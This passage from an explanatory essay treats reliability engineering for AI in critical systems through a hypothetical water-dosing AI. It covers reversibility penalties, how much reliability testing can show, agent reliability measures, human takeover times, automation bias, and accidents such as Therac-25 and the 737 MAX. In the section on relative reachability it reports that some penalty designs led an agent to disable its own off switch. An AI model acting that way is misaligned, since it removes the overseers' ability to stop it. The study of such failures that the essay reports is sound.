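Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require an exploring agent to keep a way back. Someone may recall the agent at any time, so it may follow only policies that would then get it home with at least a chosen probability. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough. In one of their examples, the agent is sure that one of two routes leads home but doesn't know which, so going out is unsafe. A plant that has a recovery procedure for every fault but no way to tell which fault has occurred is in much the same position.

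Deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, but it rules out some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring 2 km² of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could never leave. Without the safety condition, it soon did so, and it reduced the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units. It reduced the uncertainty by 7,680 units when the required probability of return was 98%, and by 35,975 when it was 70%. Some caution helped the rover learn more, but it learned less at 98% than at 70%. A guaranteed return was no longer possible. A 2% chance of losing a rover may be acceptable, but a 2% chance of failing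 to reverse a fault at a chemical plant would be very high.

An agent that can return may still be unsafe on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares methods on similar Martian terrain and concludes that an agent needs both safe ground and a way back. An agent that ignored the way back soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. Another that considered only whether it could return treated every place as reachable and explored unsafely. Similarly, waterworks staff can always refill a tank with clean water, but this does not undo any harm to people who drank the last batch.

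Both approaches treat a place as either recoverable or not, and this loses information about how much damage is permanent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent penalised for making its starting state unreachable gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Once it has broken one, it has no reason to spare the rest. Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states have become harder to reach:

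$$d(s,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \max\big(\text{reach}(b \to x) - \text{reach}(s \to x),\, 0\big)$$

Here s is the current state, b is a baseline state, N is the number of states, and reach measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. In a small test world, an agent could push a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the side. The agent could not return to exactly the starting arrangement after either push, so the simple penalty was the same for both, and the agent took the shorter path. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more, so the agent took the longer path.

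The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent irreversible changes that other people want. In another test, an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer could not eat it. A dosing AI with such a penalty might keep good water in the tank because drinking it cannot be undone. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, some versions of the penalty lead the agent to rescue a vase for a reward and then put it back where it will break. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, including the delayed effects of both.

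They also found that some versions of the penalty led an agent to disable its own off switch, so a measure intended to limit irreversible effects can reduce controllability. The exact calculation is impractical beyond very small test worlds. It also weights all states equally, so a designer would still have to specify that keeping people alive matters more than keeping a box out of a corner.

Grinsztajn and colleagues train a classifier on the order of events, which avoids calculating reachability. If an agent often sees an intact vase before a broken one and never the other way round, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. They prove that, with an ideal estimator, the score is at least half the true probability that the agent will return under its current policy. A score near zero therefore reliably identifies an action that this agent is unlikely to undo. A high score does not prove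 that an action is reversible, and mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is the more dangerous error.

The agent can treat a low score as a penalty, which a large enough reward may outweigh, or as a reason to block the action. In a test where stepping on grass spoiled it permanently, an agent that blocked low-scoring actions learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training, though it learned more slowly. If the threshold for blocking is too low, the agent carries out some irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent may never learn the task.

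Later researchers have tried to correct these estimates' weaknesses. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier to check whether an agent's current state is irreversible, so that the agent can call for human intervention. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that a fixed time window misses longer routes back and that one threshold does not suit every situation. It replaces the classifier with an estimate continually updated from experience and adds an explicit rollback to an earlier state.

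Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify another problem with judging reversibility by the order of events. An object lying on the floor beyond a robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, so a classifier cannot tell whether it is harmlessly at rest or lost for good. Their benchmark instead saves a simulation's state, searches for a way back and then restores the saved state. A failed search doesn't prove that no way back exists, and engineers cannot save and restore a real plant this way, but the method lets researchers vary reversibility while keeping the rest of the task almost unchanged.

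One of their experiments comes close to a direct test of the formula. A simulated robot arm pushed an object around a table, with no outside help if the object fell off. As the target moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object lost rose from 10% to 95%. The researchers then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. The object left the table as often as before, but the arm could now retrieve it, and no run ended with a permanent loss.

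Shaik and Venkataraman also built a safety shield that takes over when an action looks irreversible. In a navigation task, it reduced the share of runs that ended in a small trap from 63% to zero, but with a much larger trap the share fell only from 89% to 88%. In the tabletop task, the shield's detector predicted falls almost perfectly, yet when the target was near the edge, about 95% of runs still ended in a loss because the arm could not reach round the sliding object to stop it. Similarly, an operator who gets an accurate warning ten seconds before contaminated water reaches the first homes may be unable to stop it.

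### When delay does harm and small errors add up

Waiting can also do permanent harm, which weakens the argument for extra caution because that argument depends on waiting to keep the owner's options open. If the waterworks' old dosing method makes people ill, a year's trial of a better one means a year of illness that nobody can undo. Suppose that in the worked case the trial year also brings a permanent loss of 10 that immediate deployment would prevent. Irrevocable deployment is then better than the trial up to a fault probability of about 29%, twice the earlier limit. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule for investments, which is to commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. An owner who applies this rule to a critical system has to count the irreversible losses from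 waiting as well as those from deploying.

The same is true of single actions. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. The unchanged dose in the storm is similar. A rule that makes the AI ask permission for every irreversible action would not help unless it also covered irreversible omissions.

Compensation can make an error look more reversible than it is. If a factory's AI ruins a batch of paint, money can replace the batch, which for the owner is nearly as good as undoing the error. But if a waterworks' AI lets through contaminated water that permanently injures someone, money cannot undo the injury. That person may be owed a payment, but R remains zero. Insuring the waterworks against every claim would therefore not justify letting its AI fail more often.

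Finally, errors that people can reverse one at a time may together do lasting damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) give the examples of carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for roughly 120 years, and asbestos, where the risk of disease seems to depend on how long a person is exposed. Suppose the dosing AI often adds slightly too much of a corrosive chemical. The next dose, 15 minutes later, corrects each error, so each looks harmless and almost perfectly reversible, but the corrosion adds up and after some years the pipes leak.

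The formula misses this damage because it treats each failure separately. Moldovan and Abbeel give a related example in which an action is safe under one policy and unsafe under another, because safety depends on how often the agent visits a state as well as on which states it visits. For effects that build up, the engineers therefore need to set a limit on the total, such as the corrosion the pipes can stand in 30 years, and derive the tolerable rate of small errors from that limit.

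## How much reliability can be demonstrated for an AI component?

A limit on dangerous failures is of little use unless engineers can show that the component stays within it. The obvious way is to run the AI and count its dangerous failures. Suppose it makes n decisions, each with the same independent chance p of being dangerously wrong. The chance of getting through all n without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the testers need a run so long that a component with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

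$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Under the rule of three, the component must get through about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. The same formula is the source of the requirement that 29 out of 29 drivers cope before a car maker can claim that 90% of drivers would.

For the invented waterworks, it is easier to count in plant-years, where one plant-year is one plant running for one year:

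| Safeguards after the AI | Limit on dangerous doses | Failure-free plant-years needed | Dosing decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in 10,000 years | 30,000 | 1.05 billion |
| Operator catches 90% | One in 1,000 years | 3,000 | 105 million |
| Operator catches 90%, and staff drain 90% of what he misses | One in 100 years | 300 | 10.5 million |

If the AI sets one dangerous dose during the test, the testers need about 4.7/p trials in total instead of 3/p. If the developers then correct the fault, the corrected AI counts as a new component, and the count of trials starts again at zero. The AI described earlier sets about ten dangerous doses a year, so it would probably fail the test within a few months, but confirming that a component is very good takes extremely long.

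### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for 114 years before the first failure.

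Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement in a program as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to below 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure early on, and 70 times by the 130th failure. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and fixing the remaining ones improves the program less and less. The paper also cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused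 an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Testing faster than real time looks more promising for the dosing AI. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing could show that a system that decides once a day meets even the flight requirement. At that speed, a simulator could test the 10.5 million dosing decisions in 12 days and the full 1.05 billion in a little over three years.

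Testers are then short of realistic conditions. If the waterworks has 20 years of river records, replaying them 15 times produces 300 simulated years but only 20 years' worth of storms. The decisions within one storm aren't independent trials either, because the AI faces much the same muddy water each time. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) adds that testers must draw their cases at random from an accurate operational profile and have a correct way to judge every result. For the dosing AI, they would need to know the range of safe doses in every simulated condition, including conditions that nobody at the works has seen.

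*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Driverless fleets have since driven much farther than the 1.3 million miles Google's cars had covered by then, but no developer could have gathered such evidence before putting the cars on the road. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to bound their rate.

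The standards do not resolve this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What engineers can add to a test

Aircraft makers sell planes without first testing them for 100,000 years because their engineers also have reasons to trust the design. Bayesian statistics can combine these reasons with the test results. The calculation starts from a prior belief about the failure rate, based on those reasons, and updates it with the results.

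Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer who knows nothing about the program beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability of another t hours without one is:

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. The same starting point gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which agrees with the rule of three. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, by the 50% criterion, a claim of one failure in a billion hours would require about 115,000 years of testing.

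A stronger prior belief can shorten the test, but most of the conclusion then rests on that belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start. A good track record doesn't justify that much belief. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the engineers have no other reason to trust it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes in a row, that is 91%, which leaves a substantial chance that the tenth product will miss its target.

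Conservative Bayesian inference asks for a more limited belief. The engineers state only their confidence θ that the component contains no dangerous faults, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Let x be the chance that a faulty component would survive a test of n hours. Given that the component has survived, its chance of surviving 10n more is:

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,x^{11}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,x}$$

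With θ at 95%, the probability of 10n more hours without failure is above 96% even for the least favourable value of x. The observer with no prior knowledge would put it at 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat n failure-free hours, together with strong prior confidence, as support for about 10n more.

They use this multiplier to introduce an aircraft in stages, which they call bootstrapping. A small fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing would support. A good first year then supports a second year with more aircraft and more flight hours, and so on. Koopman objects that the earliest users bear more risk, and he accepts the method only if the engineers had well-founded confidence at the start. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the extra risk but consider the method ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day.

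The guarantee then depends on θ, the engineers' confidence that the component is free of faults. If they can justify only 50% confidence, the guaranteed chance falls from 96% to about 60%. With no confidence, the method guarantees nothing. Even experts can be overconfident that a component is free of faults. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the intensive and expensive analyses behind claims of extremely improbable accidents are often wrong.

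For ordinary critical software, engineers earn this confidence by understanding the system. They identify its hazards, write requirements to address them, and check each step from the requirements to the finished code. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that for anything beyond everyday risks, testing alone is not enough, and the remaining confidence has to come from this understanding. They consider such understanding infeasible for current machine learning, because developers arrive at a learned component's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its inner workings in enough detail. In their view, improving the AI's performance does not by itself justify a claim that its failures will stay below some limit.

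They contrast their position with attempts to justify trust in the AI itself through careful training, built-in restrictions and automated examination. They see merit in both approaches, but where a failure would be serious, they would rather put simpler, well-understood safety monitors around the AI than rely on the AI to be right.

### What changes when the component has learned its behaviour

Littlewood and Strigini point out that software can fail on a particular combination of inputs even if it handled similar ones correctly. This makes it unlike a bridge, which will hold a light lorry if it holds a heavy one. A learned component has the same problem as other software, and it is most likely to fail on combinations missing from its training data. If the developers of the dosing AI take their test cases from the same mostly calm records as its training data, the test may omit those combinations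 too, and the AI may pass easily.

Another difficulty is the lack of a complete specification. A programmer can check ordinary code against a written description of what it should do, but no document lists the right dose for every combination of sensor readings. If one existed, a programmer could turn it into ordinary code. The engineers can at least specify the result, such as the acceptable range of chlorine levels in the tank. This lets them recognise a bad dose after the AI has set it, but not prove beforehand that the AI will never set one.

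Updates also interrupt evidence collection. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) insist in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that reliability evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so developers must retest whatever a change to the model, data or tools might affect. Suppose the supplier retrains the dosing AI once a year, and nobody can show that the old results still apply to the new version. Collecting 300 plant-years before the next update would then take 300 waterworks. A company with ten works would collect ten plant-years, which would support a limit of about one dangerous dose in three years. The evidence can also stop applying without an update, for example if a new factory upstream changes the river water.

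Even 300 waterworks may provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would. If they are all in one region and the year is dry, none of their AIs has operated during a storm. In the next wet year they may all fail in the same week, because every copy responds to muddy water in the same way.

A second, different AI helps less than the average failure rates suggest. Suppose the waterworks alerts the operator whenever two AIs disagree, so that a bad dose goes unnoticed only if both are wrong. Each fails as often as the dosing AI described earlier, which is a hundred times more likely to err in a storm than in calm water. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both will be wrong about once in 14 years, nearly always in a storm. Multiplying their average failure rates gives about once in 320 years, because it ignores that storms make both more likely to fail. Littlewood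 and Strigini describe this effect for separately written programs. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ordinary testing can easily miss such joint failures. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low. Pan and colleagues cite recent work in which AI agents built on the same model also tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities.

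Failures of a single system can also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues examined how often safety drivers or the cars themselves ended automated driving in four companies' Californian road tests between 2017 and 2019. For two of the companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as they would if failures were independent. Once the calculation allowed for this extra variation, Waymo's apparent improvement over the period could no longer be distinguished from chance.

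### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent here is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Developers mostly report the share of tasks an agent completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) proposes 12 other measures in four groups, derived from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

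An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. If p is its success rate over repeated attempts at one task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². One agent might succeed on 80% of its attempts at every task, while another always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 0.36 and the second has a consistency of 1. The second is easier to use safely because its owner can find the tasks it fails and avoid using it for them. High consistency isn't enough by itself, since a dosing AI that fails in every storm is also consistent.

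Robustness compares the agent's accuracy under disturbances with its normal accuracy. Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination matters most to operators who can't check everything, because it lets them concentrate on the doubtful cases. Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how severe the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters.

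Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent repeated every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

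Over 24 months of releases, agents' accuracy improved much more than their reliability. The overall reliability score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Most coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when researchers merely reworded the instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules. Discrimination, the ability to tell their own successes from failures, improved on the customer-service tasks but worsened on GAIA for some of the newest models.

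The overall score partly reflects choices that would not suit every critical system. An agent loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route or at a different cost, which might not matter at a waterworks. Most models were close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores could not rise much. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one software framework for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations.

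The tests are also far too small to support a safety claim. If an agent had completed all 26 customer-service tasks five times without a mistake, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 2.3%, provided the 130 runs could be treated as independent. At that rate, an AI making 35,040 dosing decisions a year could set about 800 bad doses a year.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements increase with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

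### How much control and reversal have to make up

The rule of three also gives the size of the gap that testing leaves. If an AI has run for T plant-years without a dangerous failure, the evidence supports a failure rate below 3/T per year. To keep within the tolerable rate of harm, control and reversal must then satisfy:

$$(1-C)(1-R) \le \frac{H_{\text{tolerable}} \times T}{3}$$

This again sets the exposure to 1. A company that runs the same AI unchanged at ten works for three years collects 30 plant-years. Since the tolerable rate is one harmful release in 10,000 years, no more than one bad dose in 1,000 may get through. The operator and the drain together let one in 100 through, which is ten times too many. The company could close the gap by draining 99% of the batches the operator misses or by adding an automatic device that stops 90% of the bad doses that remain.

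Dividing the work this way also makes it easier to test. The company cannot speed up the river, but it can feed false sensor readings to the control room and see whether the operator notices. If he catches all of about 30 staged failures, the company can claim that he catches at least 90%. Another 30 successful trials would support the same claim for the drain. These trials and 300 failure-free plant-years for the AI would replace the 30,000 plant-years that the AI would need by itself.

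The replacement is not quite equivalent. If each of the three claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. The trials of the drain also have to use failures that the operator has missed. Thirty daytime drills with an operator who expects them are poor evidence of what he will do at night, in a storm, after a year in which the AI has made no mistakes.

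## Can human operators control a failing system in time?

To test control, car makers put ordinary drivers in a car that fails or reaches its limits, without telling them what is coming, and count how many cope. As noted earlier, 20 successes out of 20 support a claim that only about 85% of drivers can cope, and a claim of 90% takes 29 out of 29. Small trials can also mislead. Even if 99% of drivers could cope, all 29 would do so in only about three trials out of four, and if only 85% could, a trial of 20 drivers would still pass about one time in 25.

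In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich had 39 drivers follow another car around a German test track for about half an hour. Twenty used Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and keeps its distance while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. The other 19 drove the same car model by hand. At the end, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and exposed a dummy obstacle that Autopilot could not avoid without the driver's help.

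All 19 manual drivers avoided the obstacle, but three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit it. The difference in crashes could be chance in samples this small. The difference in safety margin was clearer, because half the Autopilot drivers crashed or came within a second of crashing, and none of the manual drivers did. With three failures in 20, a car maker could claim only that about two thirds of drivers would cope, which would not justify anything better than C3, the worst controllability class. None of the drivers had used such a system before. With experience, drivers might learn the system's limits, but they might also trust it more.

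### Watching the road without acting

Drivers can look at a hazard and still not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers and automation that was very reliable but needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to see the threat and also understand that they must act.

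This makes it hard to monitor whether a supervisor is ready. Wiggerich points out that production cars can check a driver's hands and eyes but not whether the driver has understood the situation. Similarly, requiring a waterworks operator to sit facing the screen doesn't show whether the operator understands what is on it.

People can also come to trust automation quickly. In *Do you trust me?*, after a couple of hours on public roads in an apparently automated car, most participants trusted it enough not to intervene when it swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. Leaving the car alone may have been sensible there, but people who do so would probably be slow to correct a swerve in the wrong direction. In a simulator experiment, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers supervising the automation started braking or steering later than manual drivers and had less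 time left to avoid a collision.

### How long people need

Some cars let the driver do other things until the car asks them to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on such requests in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. In 520 cases from earlier research, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

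Most drivers respond fairly quickly to a request to take control, but a few take much longer, so an engineer who plans for the average leaves the slow ones without enough time. Researchers often allow seven seconds, which some of the reviewed work suggests is too short for most drivers in real conditions. Recommended allowances range from 5 to 15 seconds. If the request comes much earlier, drivers who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

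A driver who has started to turn the wheel may not yet have regained control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports 540 takeovers in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button. They needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car, and the slowest needed 21.2 seconds. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to prevent a collision.

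Controllability is therefore the probability that somebody completes the whole response before it is too late:

$$C = \Pr\big(T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{act}} \le T_{\text{available}}\big)$$

The time available to the operator is the process safety time, which starts with the failure, not with the alarm. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a crash in which a car with Level 2 assistance took a motorway exit without slowing down. The assistance then switched itself off without warning, and the driver did not react until just before the car hit the guardrail.

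The researchers recreated this kind of curve on a test track, along with a straight road blocked by an obstacle, and drove two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers through both. Neither car asked the driver to take over. On the curve, any warning came only about half a second before the car left its lane. The researchers estimate that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering, so someone who waits for such a warning has almost no chance of staying in the lane. For braking, their estimate is 4.12 seconds. Both estimates come from two experienced drivers who knew about the test, so an ordinary driver would probably need longer.

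The operator at the hypothetical waterworks has hours to respond and needs minutes to raise the dose, so his main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong.

### Why better automation can weaken control

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why people find it so difficult to supervise automation. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research suggesting that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose practice at the task, yet they need more skill than normal operation requires because they take over mainly when something has gone wrong.

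Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a chlorine pump at the waterworks is slowly clogging. The AI keeps raising the pump's setting, so the chlorine level stays normal and the operator sees no reason to act. When the pump reaches its maximum, the level drops and he has to deal with a fault that has been growing for weeks. If he had set the doses himself, he would probably have noticed that the pump needed ever higher settings.

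Bainbridge's argument implies that C depends on F in the formula for the rate of harm. Suppose the dosing AI sets ten dangerous doses a year and the operator catches 90% of them, so he misses one. An improved AI sets only one a year, but the operator pays less attention because he sees so few errors, and he catches only 30%. The number he misses falls only from 1 to 0.7 a year, although the AI is ten times as reliable. These catch rates are invented. An engineer who measures C with the old AI and reuses it for the new one is assuming that the operator's attention does not depend on how often the AI fails.

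If the AI met its required reliability, the operator would get almost no practice with real failures. At a limit of one dangerous dose in 1,000 years, he would have about a 3% chance of encountering one in a 30-year career. His employer would have to rely on exercises to keep him ready.

### Three accidents in which control failed

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, relied on its operator to confirm actions. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, which the operator could dismiss by pressing P to proceed. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, wrote in a Military Times opinion piece that these messages were so common and so rarely meaningful that operators restarted the machine out of habit. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case, an operator restarted the machine several times without knowing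 that each restart delivered another overdose. After each attempt, the console showed that the machine had delivered no dose, according to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation.

Suppose a machine like this stops 20 times a working day for harmless reasons and once in several years for a deadly one. An operator who always presses P to continue makes the right choice more than 99.9% of the time but prevents none of the dangerous failures. A designer who counts the confirmation step as a safeguard needs to know how often operators refuse when they should, which a record of thousands of correct confirmations does not show.

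On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The system sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

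The driver had a brake pedal and full authority to use it, but Uber did little to keep her attentive. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the driver. Uber's automated system also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while it was driving. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers and poor safeguards against complacency.

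Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pitched up too steeply. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

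Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the NTSB reported in 2019 that these tests reproduced only the nose-down movement and not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the real flights, the same false readings also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to find the urgent problem among several others, a harder task than the one in Boeing's tests, and pilots' manuals had not explained MCAS before the first crash. The Ethiopian crew cut the power that MCAS used to move the tail surface, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not move the surface back by hand.

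### Checking what an AI proposes

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. This can weaken human approval as a safeguard, even though checking a definite proposal sounds easier than watching for a rare failure. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

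In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the cases, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

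Combining people with an AI brought a gain of 0.46 over the people alone when the people were better at the task, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. When one group of researchers used the same experimental design for three tasks, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews earlier face-matching studies and reports that people aided by an AI were never more accurate than the AI alone.

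The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. As AI systems improve, they are likely to outperform people working alone on more tasks, and on such tasks, giving people the final say made the results worse on average. However, most experiments measured average performance, which does not settle whether human review is worthwhile in critical systems. A reviewer who introduces several small errors but prevents one disaster can still be worth having.

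The loss also reveals a gap in the formula, in which people only ever remove errors. Let p be the probability that the AI's output is dangerously wrong, and b the probability that the operator replaces a safe output with a dangerous one. The probability of a dangerous output after review is then:

$$p_{\text{after}} = p\,(1-C) + (1-p)\,b$$

When failures are rare, the second term can easily be the larger one. The dosing AI sets about ten dangerous doses in 35,040 decisions. An operator who replaces a safe dose with a dangerous one once in 3,500 decisions adds about ten more. Even if he caught every one of the AI's errors, the town would be no safer. A test of an operator therefore has to include many cases in which the AI is right, to show how often he makes things worse.

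*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that such experiments underestimate what people can do because they rarely give participants a chance to learn. The paper reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's result. The typical study gave participants 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never revealed the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the outcome of each case.

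Together, the person and the AI scored 0.12 higher than the better of the two alone with this feedback and 0.17 lower without it, though neither figure clearly differed from zero. When the AI also explained its output, they scored 0.30 higher with feedback and 0.31 lower without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out whether such explanations tend to be right. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may be due to something else about the studies that provided it.

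Operators at the waterworks have difficulty learning this way. The laboratory result arrives hours after the decision, and nearly all of the AI's doses are good, so operators mostly learn that they can safely accept its doses without intervening.

### Loss of skill

Operators may also get worse at the task they are supposed to take over. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI that helps find growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

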